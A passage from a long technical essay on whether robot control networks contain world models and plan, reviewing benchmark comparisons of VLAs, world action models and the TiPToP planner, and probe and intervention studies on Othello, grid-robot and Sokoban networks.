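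About 98.5% of the robot data showed NEO picking things up or putting them down, so ironing a shirt and opening a sliding door were new to the robot. 1X ran each test task 30 times and reports stable success across different kinds of action, though pouring and drawing remained difficult. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts with one generated video, and in 45% when it could use the best of eight. Some of the videos showed NEO picking up the whole box instead, and NEO almost never succeeded when it carried out a bad video.

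NEO finishes the motions from one generated video without generating another, so visual correction can't explain its success on these short tasks. Familiarity still might, because a task the robot has never performed may be common in its video model's training data. Web video, for example, shows many people ironing shirts.

### Searching a predictive model for good actions

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, turns each camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change that list, without generating pictures. A search program can use these predictions to plan as Zhu describes. It encodes images of the current scene and the goal, then chooses the motions whose predicted encoding is closest to the goal's.

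Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, note that after training on 62 hours of robot data, V-JEPA 2 could plan manipulation tasks it hadn't practised. But V-JEPA 2 takes its goal as an image, and Bruce G's test gives the goal in text, so another component would have to work out what the finished task should look like.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) measures how much a predictive model of this kind contributes. A VLA proposed eight actions, and the model predicted the result of each and picked the one that best fitted the next subgoal. Success rose from 65% to 77% on sixteen trained tasks, and from 25% to 49% on new variants of familiar types of object. With an untrained predictor, the system did worse than the VLA alone, so the gain came from what the predictor had learned and not just from having eight proposals.

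The robot was thus about twice as likely to pass one of the new variants with the predictive model as without it. On tasks with new objects or new motions, success rates stayed near zero with or without the model, because it could only choose among the VLA's proposals and none of them was any good. A tester who saw only those failures might conclude that the robot had no predictive model, even though its model was nearly as useful as a simulator on the tasks where the researchers compared the two.

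### A planner made of separate parts

TiPToP, a system from MIT, has no network that maps images to motions and learned from no robot data. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe how it handles the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray" when a can of Sprite stands in front of one of the packets:

1. A camera on the wrist takes one pair of images, and a network estimates the distance to every point in them.
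2. Other networks outline the objects and suggest places to grip them.
3. A vision-language model from Google identifies the crackers and translates the instruction into a logical goal, in which one packet is on each tray.
4. A planning program lists sequences of actions that would reach the goal, and looks for grips, positions and paths that avoid collisions. Every sequence that starts by grasping the blocked packet fails this check, so the program settles on a longer one that moves the can first.
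5. The arm carries out the entire plan without looking again.

The researchers compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a version of the VLA π0.5 trained further on 350 hours of demonstrations. Over 165 trials in 28 scenes, TiPToP succeeded 98 times and the VLA 55 times. An outside team ran 75 of these trials on its own robot, and there TiPToP succeeded 42 times and the VLA 27 times. The gap was much wider in the 40 trials that TiPToP's designers ran, with 28 successes for TiPToP and 9 for the VLA.

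The results vary so much by scene type that the overall score is a poor guide. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, with each system's success rate used as its probability of passing.

| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 0.8 |
| Irrelevant objects present | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 2.3 |
| Instruction needs interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 2.6 |
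| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 3.8 |

Suppose a tester considers the two systems equally likely to be controlling the arm. A pass on a simple scene makes the VLA slightly more likely, while a pass on a scene with several steps raises the probability that it is the planner to 79%. These figures describe two particular systems, and some of the difference has little to do with planning. For example, Google's vision-language model probably explains the success in picking out "the largest toy". Scenes with an obstacle in the way most clearly call for planning, but the two labelled as such had only ten trials for each system. TiPToP succeeded in five and the VLA in two, a difference that could easily be chance.

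TiPToP fits Bruce G's description quite well. It has a model of the table, uses it, and plans from a goal given in text. But engineers wrote the part of the model that predicts what actions do. They specified when the arm can pick up an object and what changes when it puts the object down. Shen and colleagues added whiteboard wiping in less than a day by writing new logical terms for an eraser and a clean surface, a rule for the wiping action and a program for the strokes. MIT's *Robots That Think Before They Act* describes the system as building "a mental model of the environment", which is fair if it means the system as a whole. It would be wrong to credit the vision-language model with the physical reasoning, because TiPToP queries that model only once, for object labels and a goal.

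The hand-built model is also accurate only in some respects. By default it fills in the hollows of every object, which makes a banana much fatter, and TiPToP failed to put a banana in a bin in all ten simulated trials, while the VLA succeeded nine times. TiPToP also plans as if every grip will hold. It failed in 55 of a further 173 trials, and 31 of those failures came from bad grips, 13 from wrong shapes, and only five from the planning program failing to find a plan.

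### Comparisons with VLAs on the same new tasks

World action models are policies that learn to predict future video as well as motions. They usually start from a pretrained video generator. Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA built one called DreamZero, which generates 1.6 seconds of video and the matching motions together. After the robot moves, real images replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

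The researchers defined a task by its motion and type of object. Folding a shirt of a different colour and size counted as familiar, but folding socks counted as new if the training data contained only shirts. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero averaged 39.5% of the possible progress over 80 runs. The best VLA averaged 16.3%, although it had learned from thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same 500 hours as DreamZero. VLAs without that earlier robot training made almost no progress.

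Those figures include partial credit for unfinished tasks. On a second robot, each model attempted 20 new tasks twice. DreamZero finished 9 of its 40 runs (22.5%), compared with 5 (12.5%) for the VLA GR00T N1.6 and 3 (7.5%) for the VLA π0.5. With so few runs, the advantage in complete successes is suggestive at most. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which can earn partial credit without any understanding of the task.

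Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, compared more systems on LIBERO-Plus and a two-armed benchmark with similar changes. On the two-armed benchmark, the world action model LingBot-VA succeeded in 74.2% of runs and π0.5 in 58.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% and the best world action model, Cosmos-Policy, in 82.2%. The likelihood ratios for a pass, world action model to π0.5, are about 1.3 and 0.96, so a pass is very weak evidence of which kind of system produced it.

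π0.5 had learned from a much wider range of robot and web data, whereas Cosmos-Policy went straight from video pretraining to a small set of demonstrations of the test tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that varied data can make up for the lack of an explicit world model. As with π0.7, the success rates can't settle whether the variety gave π0.5 a predictive model of its own or just closer examples to interpolate between.

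Robots with built-in video prediction also tend to do poorly when the camera moves. LingBot-VA succeeded in 89.0% of runs under new lighting but in only 28.9% when the main camera moved. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) reports a similar gap for another world action model, which succeeded 94.3% of the time under new lighting and 51.2% from new viewpoints. These systems can evidently predict how a scene will look from a familiar angle without having a reliable model of where things are in space.

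A larger comparison mixes all three families. On MolmoSpaces, a simulated household benchmark, Shen and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of each of nine picking and placing tasks. Among systems that hadn't trained on the benchmark's own data, the overall success rates were:

| System | Design | Success |
|---|---|---|
| TiPToP | Planner | 46.1% |
| WALL-OSS-0.5 | VLA | 41.3% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | World action model | 37.8% |
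| Psi-R2 | World action model | 27.6% |
| MolmoAct2-DROID | VLA | 24.7% |
| π0.5-DROID | VLA | 13.6% |

A VLA trained on the benchmark's data scored 60.1%, higher than all of them. These scores are a poor way to tell which systems had a built-in model.

### Prediction or extra video data?

DreamZero's advantage over VLAs could come from either of two differences. It predicts the future, and it starts from a network trained on an enormous amount of video, whereas VLAs usually start from networks trained on still images and text.

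More video helps. When Ye and colleagues added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, DreamZero's average progress on them rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. DreamZero's design hadn't changed, and the added video contained no robot motions to imitate. When 1X left out the first-person video of people, NEO did about as well on a familiar task but never succeeded in scrubbing a dish.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of prediction by training several versions of one system, all starting from the same video generator and using the same robot recordings.

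| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Generates future video, then acts | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Learned to predict video, but generates none when acting | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Learned only the motions | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Training the policy to predict video improved it, even with no additional data, but having it generate the video while acting made almost no difference. Yuan and colleagues suggest that prediction may help mainly by teaching the network about the world during training, and that the network can then use what it learned without generating video.

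But the systems had trained on these tasks. *iWAM* (Kapoor, Mark and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on both the original LIBERO tasks and new ones. On the original tasks, a version that imagined the future scored 98.5% and one that didn't scored 97.6%, much as before. The scores were 96.7% and 9.2% in unfamiliar simulated scenes (120 runs each), and 80.0% and 13.3% on a real robot (60 runs each). The version without imagination often handled the wrong object or didn't try again after missing a grasp.

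So a pass on a trained task is equally probable with or without an imagined future, but a pass in the new simulated scenes is more than ten times as probable with one. This is the best evidence in favour of Bruce G's inference from robots of known design, and it supports the insistence on variants. But the ratio depends heavily on which system is used for comparison. π0.5, which has no built-in predictor, succeeded in 65.0% of runs on the same simulated tasks, which lowers the ratio to about 1.5. A system stripped of a part it relies on may be much weaker than one designed without that part.

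Even π0.5's score is uncertain. It put the banana in the bin in 9 of 20 runs in this study, but in 9 of 10 when Shen and colleagues tested it on a simulated task of the same name.

Predicting the future doesn't make up for narrow training either. When Kapoor and colleagues trained both versions only on LIBERO and then moved the objects, the version that predicted the future succeeded in 10.9% of runs and the other in 10.5%. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) also found mixed effects from adding future prediction to a VLA. Overall robustness improved, but some versions got slightly worse at handling reworded instructions.

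The system that gives *iWAM* its name runs the video model once and passes the network's internal activity to the part that chooses motions, without ever generating a picture of the future. The researchers trained the model so that this activity would carry information about one specific future. The system succeeded in 93.3% of runs in the new simulated scenes, nearly as often as the version that generated the future in full. A robot can therefore benefit from prediction without producing a forecast that an observer could see, which makes it harder to rule out that an ordinary VLA does something similar.

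### Whether the imagined future guides the motions

A robot can have a predictive model and succeed for some other reason. On the LIBERO tasks used in training, the version that predicted the future would have done almost as well without doing so. Its success on those tasks was therefore weak evidence of a world model, even though it had one.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, tested whether the future that a world action model predicts matches what its actions bring about. After the robot acted, they scored how closely the real image matched the predicted one. They tested Cosmos-Policy on kitchen tasks and LingBot-VA on tasks with two arms.

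Agreement was generally higher in successful runs. When one successful and one failed run were picked at random, the successful run had the higher score 77% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA. These figures overstate the difference because the researchers calculated them only for tasks on which successful runs had the higher average.

On other tasks, including turning on a tap, the predictions matched what happened more closely in failed runs than in successful ones. The robot had stalled and the predicted scene hardly changed, so the prediction was easy to get right. High agreement can therefore come from a system that predicts very little about how objects respond to its actions, and a fair test has to measure agreement at moments when something moves.

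The researchers also used agreement to choose actions. The system predicted eight futures and took the action whose future was closest to their average. The success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% in the kitchen and from 90.2% to 93.0% with two arms. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Agreement between the imagined future and the robot's motions doesn't establish that the first causes the second. A network that generates both together might produce each separately from the same internal information. Ye and colleagues report that DreamZero carries out whatever its video shows, including mistakes, and that most of its failures begin with a bad video. We would expect this if the video guided the robot, but also if the video and the motions had a common source. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found more signs of future-oriented features inside world action models than inside VLAs, but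 describes its evidence as associative, not causal.

The other designs leave less doubt about the predictive model's role. NEO's second network works from frames of the generated video, so the instruction can affect the motions only by changing the video. TiPToP's software finishes a plan before the arm moves, and the arm then follows it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, replacing the trained predictor with an untrained one removed the benefit, which shows directly that the benefit came from the predictions. In each case, the researchers knew where the predictive model was, so they could trace its effect by following its output or replacing it.

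## Looking for world models inside networks

The engineers who built TiPToP know which part of it predicts the results of actions. Nobody knows which part of an ordinary VLA does this, because training adjusted millions or billions of parameters without assigning any of them a particular function. However, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers as it processes an image and an instruction. Researchers can record this internal activity and search it for information about the objects on the table. They can also change the numbers and watch what the robot does.

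### Probes and interventions

A probe is a simple function that researchers train to read a fact about the world from a network's internal activity. To look for the position of a cup, they run the network on many recorded scenes, save the activity of one layer, and fit a function that turns it into the cup's coordinates. They then test the function on scenes they held back. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the layer's activity by a fixed weight and add up the results. More flexible probes are small neural networks. If a probe is accurate on the new scenes, the layer contains information about where the cup is.

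The network may not use the information that a probe finds. Researchers can test this with an intervention, which changes the network's activity while it is running. For example, without changing the camera image, they could alter the activity until the probe's output puts the cup 10 inches further left, and see whether the arm reaches further left.

An accurate probe supports Bruce G's claim that the system has a world model and that the model matches the world. Bruce G also claims that the system uses the model when it chooses its moves, and a successful intervention supports that.

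### When internal information counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, propose criteria that researchers can check by experiment. Their example is a network that controls a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera produces an image of the living room, the network turns the image into internal activity, and later layers turn the activity into motor commands. The candidate world model is a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it. The network contains this model if

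g(internal activity) = φ(living room)

where φ simplifies the real room to the floor plan and g reads the floor plan from the activity. Both functions have to be simple. If g could be as complicated as researchers liked, it could analyse the image by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. φ has to be a simplification that people can understand, because otherwise researchers could take any output of g and call it a model.

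Three further conditions exclude less interesting cases:

- The model is learned if no equally simple function can read the floor plan from the camera image.
- The model is emergent if no equally simple function can read it from the motor commands. If the network's task were to output the robot's coordinates, finding them just before the output would be no surprise.
- The model is causal if its state determines some aspect of the output, such as which way the robot turns.

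The equations only need to hold approximately, so a network can meet the criteria and still rely partly on rules of thumb. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow for "local" models, which work only in some situations, and suspect that these are the most researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

They reject the assumption that a system with perfect accuracy must have a world model. A tic-tac-toe program could look up each sequence of moves in a table to find the next state of the board. It would never make a mistake, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. They add that arguments about world models are usually about how a system works, and often about whether it will also perform well in situations the test didn't cover.

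Bruce G's claim is also about how the system works, so it requires this stricter sense of having a model, not the sense in which Richens and colleagues' agents "contain" world models. But the tic-tac-toe table, like Block's conversation machine, is a counterexample only to a definition of having a model in terms of success. Success can still be evidence of a world model when the tasks are too varied for a table to cover them all.

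The criteria also cover only state models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg leave the effects of actions to future work, so their vacuum cleaner could meet every condition without any information about what happens when it drives into a chair.

### A board game and a simulated robot

The best-known early experiment used the game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of the squares where players had put discs, and the network never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers removed every training game that began with a particular one of the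 four possible opening moves, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network can't have memorized all the sequences.

The researchers then used probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe, a small neural network, misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

The researchers changed the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes per position without this intervention and 0.12 with it. On boards that can't occur in a real game, the figures were 2.59 and 0.06. Memories of similar games could hardly explain the success on impossible boards, so the experiment is good evidence that the network had a state model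 and used it.

Linear probes had error rates above 20% in this study. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and found that linear probes work if they label each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A probe can evidently miss information that is present in another form, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is missing. In Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), seven language models learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needed no labelled boards.

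In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) studied a task closer to Bruce G's test. Their language model wrote programs for a simulated robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The robot's five commands were move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The training data contained 500,000 random programs, each with five examples of the grid before and after the program ran, but did not include the grid's states between commands. Given new before-and-after examples, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time.

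As the model wrote each command, probes used its internal activity to predict which way the robot would be facing, how far it had moved from its starting point, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The most flexible probe scored 82.3% and a linear one 63.2%. But the internal activity might have recorded only the commands, and the probe, rather than the model, might have learned to work out their effects.

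To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands did. For example, "turn right" moved the robot forward, and "move" turned it left. They ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes to read the new states from the network's original activity. The most flexible probe's score fell from 82.3% to 76.1%, and a simpler one's fell from 79.1% to 66.7%. A plain record of commands would have been equally useful under either set of rules, so the network must have had some information about what its commands did. But a flexible probe still scored 76.1% on rules the network had never learned, so much of the original 82.3% may have come from computation in the probe itself or from states that were easy to guess.

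The evidence that the model had information about later states was weaker. The best probe scored 77.3% when predicting the state two commands ahead, while assuming that nothing would change scored 75.6%. When predicting one command ahead, the probe did worse than that assumption.

### Objects in the activity of robot policies

Finding a state model in a VLA is less surprising than finding one in the Othello network, because the VLA's camera images show where everything is. The question is which facts the network keeps. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) tried to read 224 facts about objects from OpenVLA, such as whether one object was inside another, and 12 facts about actions, such as whether the gripper had grasped something.

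Weight is more interesting than position because the camera doesn't show it directly. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, trained probes on seven VLAs to predict which of two objects was heavier. Using the activity for the objects' names, the probes were right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The weight rankings came from GPT-4.1, whose judgements agreed with measured weights only about 84% of the time, so the probes may have been somewhat more accurate than 69%. Other properties, such as an object's category or material, were much easier to read.

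Xu then tested whether six of the VLAs used information about weight. In simulated LIBERO tasks, a milk carton that had weighed 32 grams now weighed 309, and the instruction called it a "full carton of milk". In other tasks, a mug or bowl visibly held coffee or soup. People lift heavier objects more slowly, but most of the VLAs gave almost the same lifting commands as before.

Three VLAs did change their commands, but not in response to the weight. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction mentioned a full carton, but slowed just as much when it mentioned an "empty" one. Two others lifted faster when they could see the coffee or soup. These results are good evidence that a network can contain information without using it for the relevant action. They don't show that VLAs can't learn to use it, because containers in the original tasks were about as light as empty ones, so training didn't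 require them to adjust.

The success rates would have hidden this. Two of the six VLAs stayed within 5 percentage points of their original success rate when the instruction described a full container, although neither adjusted its lift to the weight. A tester who saw only that a robot had passed a variant with heavier objects might have concluded that it took weight into account, when its usual motion worked for both weights.

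A VLA can also encode an instruction without following it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that a linear probe was over 99% accurate at classifying the kind of instruction a VLA had received. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs. So the failures Fang and colleagues observed after changing an instruction don't mean the instruction never reached the later layers.

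### Probes for the effects of actions

A planner also needs a predictive model. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for one by training probes on 400 LIBERO episodes to predict how the network's encoding of the camera image would change over the next 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Depending on the group of tasks, the best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 for one step ahead and between 0.52 and 0.67 for 30 steps.

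These probes did better than probes given only the encoding of the current image, and Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. They found little evidence of one in an early version of OpenVLA, and they take this as a sign that the world model emerges during training.

Another explanation is that the internal activity encodes the robot's next motion, since producing that motion is the network's task. If the arm is about to swing left, the next images will show it further left. A probe that detects the coming motion could predict this change even if the network had no information about the motion's effects. A better comparison would give the baseline probe both the current image and the motion the network was about to output. The study also tests predictions only for actions the robot chose, while a planner needs to compare actions it may not take.

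Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, address this last problem. They studied the policy OpenVLA-OFT on a task that involved putting two mugs on two plates. At each of 404 moments, they ran 32 short sequences of motions in the simulator and recorded where the mugs went. Given the network's activity and one of these sequences, a probe predicted how the mugs would move. Its R² was between 0.90 and 0.98, depending on the mug and the direction. A simpler probe, which assumed that a given sequence has the same effect in every situation, scored between 0.80 and 0.95.

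Jeong and colleagues conclude that the activity encodes what an action will do to the objects. But the probe learned about the effects of actions from nearly 13,000 simulated outcomes, and it could combine that knowledge with a simple state model in the network. Suppose the activity contains a number that is 1 when the gripper is holding the mug and 0 when it isn't. The probe can multiply this number by the distance the gripper will rise to get the distance the mug will rise. The rule that a held mug moves with the gripper would then be in the probe, not in the network. To show that the network contains more than a state model, the probe would have to predict outcomes better from the activity than from the objects' true positions and the state of the grip.

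The researchers also used their probe to steer the robot. For each situation, they calculated what small change in the network's activity would make it output motions that, according to the probe, would raise a mug or bring it closer to a plate. The change had the intended effect at 138 of 140 moments. This method is useful for controlling a robot, but it doesn't show that the network predicts anything, because the probe supplies the predictions and the calculation finds the activity that produces the desired motion. The method could work equally well on a network that contained only a state model.

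In the study's comparison with ordinary probes, changing the activity along the direction a probe uses to read a mug's current height often lowered the mug instead of raising it. The activity that lets researchers read a property such as height may therefore differ from the activity they have to change to control it.

### Putting one task's activity into another

An intervention can also replace a network's activity completely. Grant and colleagues recorded a VLA's activity during one task and inserted it, step by step, while the same VLA faced a different scene with a different instruction. The robot might look for the soup in the new scene if the activity represented something like "pick up the soup", but it would repeat the old motion if the activity represented a particular path.

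With π0.5, the robot followed the old path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes and rarely completed the new task. It followed the old path in more than 96% of episodes with two other VLAs, but in 52.1% with SmolVLA and 57.0% with GR00T N1.5. Inserting random activity of the same strength did not produce this effect.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a real arm that had learned to stack blocks and to put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was about the toy, activity recorded during the stacking task made the arm stack the blocks instead in all 26 runs. Activity from the toy task overrode the stacking instruction in 18 of 26 runs. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 runs, and its gripper closed even if nothing was there.

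Grant and colleagues infer that the VLAs fail when someone moves an object because they have learned motions tied to fixed positions. The experiment is convincing about the part of the network it changed. But in π0.5 that part was near the end of the layers that generate the motion, where the network may already have computed where the arm should go, so replacing this activity is a little like replacing the commands. Without the inserted activity, the real arm went to the object's new position, so its policy evidently used the current image to locate the object.

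In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of π0 on a real arm by altering the models' internal activity, without further training. If changing some activity makes an arm move faster or higher, that activity affects the motion, but it needn't represent anything about the objects on the table.

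### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

Even a network that predicts events almost perfectly may not have learned the laws that govern them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, those positions follow from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned to represent solar systems using these quantities.

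They didn't look for this state in the network's activity. Instead, they tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule that a system tends to learn from a small amount of data. The test has four steps:

1. The researchers choose a world model, which specifies the state behind each input.
2. They create a small set of training examples in which the right answer depends only on that state.
3. They train the network a little further on these examples and record its answers for other inputs.
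4. They repeat this with many different sets of examples.

If the network learns in terms of the chosen state, it should give similar answers to inputs with the same state, however different they look. It should also tend to give different answers to inputs with different states. Both checks are necessary because a network that always gave the same answer would pass the first.

The orbit network did badly, often giving similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. The researchers also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems.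 When the researchers gave a comparison system the true state, the search found Newton's law.

Part of this test may have been unfair. A light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a heavy sun, so the training data contained little information about that mass. A network could model orbits very accurately without representing it. But this doesn't explain why three of the five formulas didn't include the distance.

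The same test gave poor results for Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, and about 90% or more of the networks' preferred moves were legal. They then gave each board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the networks to predict the labels from lists of moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the type of network used in most language models scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A network of the same type that had never learned Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game hadn't made the network more likely to base its predictions on the board in a new task.

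The networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. It had apparently kept the information that its original task required and lost some of the rest. This is compatible with the success of the earlier probes and interventions, which tested whether a network had a representation of the board that it could use to predict legal moves. A network's state model can be adequate for one task but of little help with another.

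These results strengthen the case for testing robots on variants with new goals. A policy trained to move cups might keep only the information it needs to grasp them, which could be enough for it to do well on new layouts. Asking it to sort the cups by whether they are empty would test whether it had learned more. However, Vafa and colleagues measure how a network learns from new examples, while a system in Bruce G's test gets only a description of the task. A robot might also fail Vafa and colleagues' test because the extra training didn't make good use of information its network already had.

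### How internal evidence can mislead

A probe may find information that was already easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a system that changes over time according to fixed laws, such as a swinging pendulum, which an observer measures with a single number at each moment. Floris Takens proved that, under mild conditions, a long enough series of these numbers determines the system's complete state. Researchers who found that state encoded in a network might credit the network with reconstructing it, when placing the measurements side by side would have been enough.

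Counts of how often words occur near each other also contain information about geography and social relations, so a simple probe may find a rough map in a language model even if the network did little to produce it. For a robot, researchers should compare a probe of the network's later layers with a probe of the raw image and a probe of a network with random weights. If all three locate a cup equally well, the results provide no evidence that training produced a state model.

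Richens and colleagues argue that using interventions to show that a system has a world model risks circular reasoning. To decide whether an intervention has succeeded, researchers need to know what the system should do in the altered situation. In Othello, the rules provide the answer. With a robot, researchers usually reason that a system with a certain goal would reach further left if it thought the cup was further left. But this assumes that the robot chooses its motions by combining a goal with a model, which is part of what they want to show. If the altered activity were simply a command to move left, the arm would also reach further left.

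Testing the same change with several goals would reduce this risk. Suppose researchers change the activity that seems to represent the cup's position, so that it represents a position further left. If the instruction is to pick up the cup, the arm should reach further left. If the instruction is to carry a tray past the cup without touching it, the arm should keep further away from the new position. If the activity were only a command to move left, the change would have the same effect in both cases. The researchers would also need to predict the motions before running the test, because almost any change in behaviour can look sensible afterwards.

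### What internal evidence would add to a pass

Evidence from inside the network is most useful when two explanations of a robot's success predict the same behaviour. It adds little in Nayebi's example of a cube hidden under one of two cups, because reliable success there already requires some record of where the cube is. It could add much more if a robot lifted full and empty cartons without dropping any, because the robot might be adjusting to each carton's weight or using the same firm, slow lift for all of them.

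Suppose a researcher considers these two explanations equally likely. A probe can read the weight from the network's activity, and the researcher changes that activity and predicts a slower lift. If the robot does adjust to weight, the lift might slow only 60% of the time, because the probe may have found activity that the robot doesn't use. If it doesn't adjust, the lift might still slow 5% of the time. A slower lift would then raise the probability that the robot adjusts from 0.5 to 0.92, while no slowing would lower it only to 0.30.

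Researchers can sometimes separate such explanations without looking inside the network. Xu did so mainly by recording the robot's lifting commands, which contain much more information than whether the carton reached the basket. Measuring behaviour in more detail is often easier than finding the right activity inside the network, and is also possible for commercial systems such as GPT-6 Astra, whose internal activity outsiders can't record.

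Researchers with access to a network's internals should collect internal evidence while the robot attempts the new variants, because a local state model may be accurate in familiar scenes but useless elsewhere. If a probe still gives the bottle's old position after someone has moved it, but the arm picks up the bottle anyway, the success must depend on some other information. An accurate reading on the new variant would be better evidence, and intervening on the network during that variant could show whether the robot relied on the information the probe found.

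Even this would usually show only that the robot uses a state model, as a feedback controller does. To support the claim about planning, researchers would have to find information in the network about the results of actions the robot is considering but hasn't taken, and then show that changing a predicted result changes the robot's choice.

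## Testing whether a system plans from a written goal

The second half of Bruce G's claim is that a successful system works out a sequence of actions to reach a goal given in text. Completing the sequence doesn't show this, because a feedback controller can sort all twelve objects one reaction at a time, without representing any command beyond the next.

Even a move that seems to need foresight can be a reaction. A policy trained on many cluttered tables may have learned to clear any object off a bucket without working out what would happen otherwise. Researchers who want evidence of planning therefore have to look inside the network or find tasks where planning and reacting lead to different moves.

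### A network that learned to plan

The best evidence from a network's internals comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. DRC has a memory and processes each picture of the board several times before choosing a move, but has no component for predicting or searching. The best version solved 99% of new levels. A system with a built-in predictive model solved 84% after the same amount of training, and an ordinary image-processing network without a memory solved 92%.

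Guez and colleagues looked for three other signs of planning in the network's behaviour: success in unfamiliar situations, learning from little data, and better results with more time to compute. DRC had trained on levels with four boxes, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven. When the researchers made it wait for up to ten steps before its first move, its success rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%. A simpler network with a memory didn't benefit from waiting.

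They chose to judge planning by behaviour, and asked whether a network that copies a planner almost perfectly should not count as planning just because it doesn't look ahead explicitly. But Bruce G's claim is about how the system reaches its choices, and closely matching a planner's choices doesn't show how the system reached them.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC network. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that the network might store its plan square by square, so they trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square of the board:

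- Will the player step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the player push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

To make a prediction about a square, each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square. Each probe had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly. Their predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

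The routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In some levels, it first marked an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the probes better predicted what it did later. But a probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so these examples are only suggestive.

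### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues therefore edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They added the pattern of activity that the probe reads as "never" to each square on the short route. They then added the pattern for the direction that leads along the long route to that route's first square. The network solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. When they edited a box's route instead of the player's, the figures were 56% to 81%. Random patterns of similar strength worked in at most about a third of cases.

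If the edit acted only as a command to turn left or right, it would explain just the first step of the detour. The network had to find the remaining steps itself, and in the examples its marked route changes to match.

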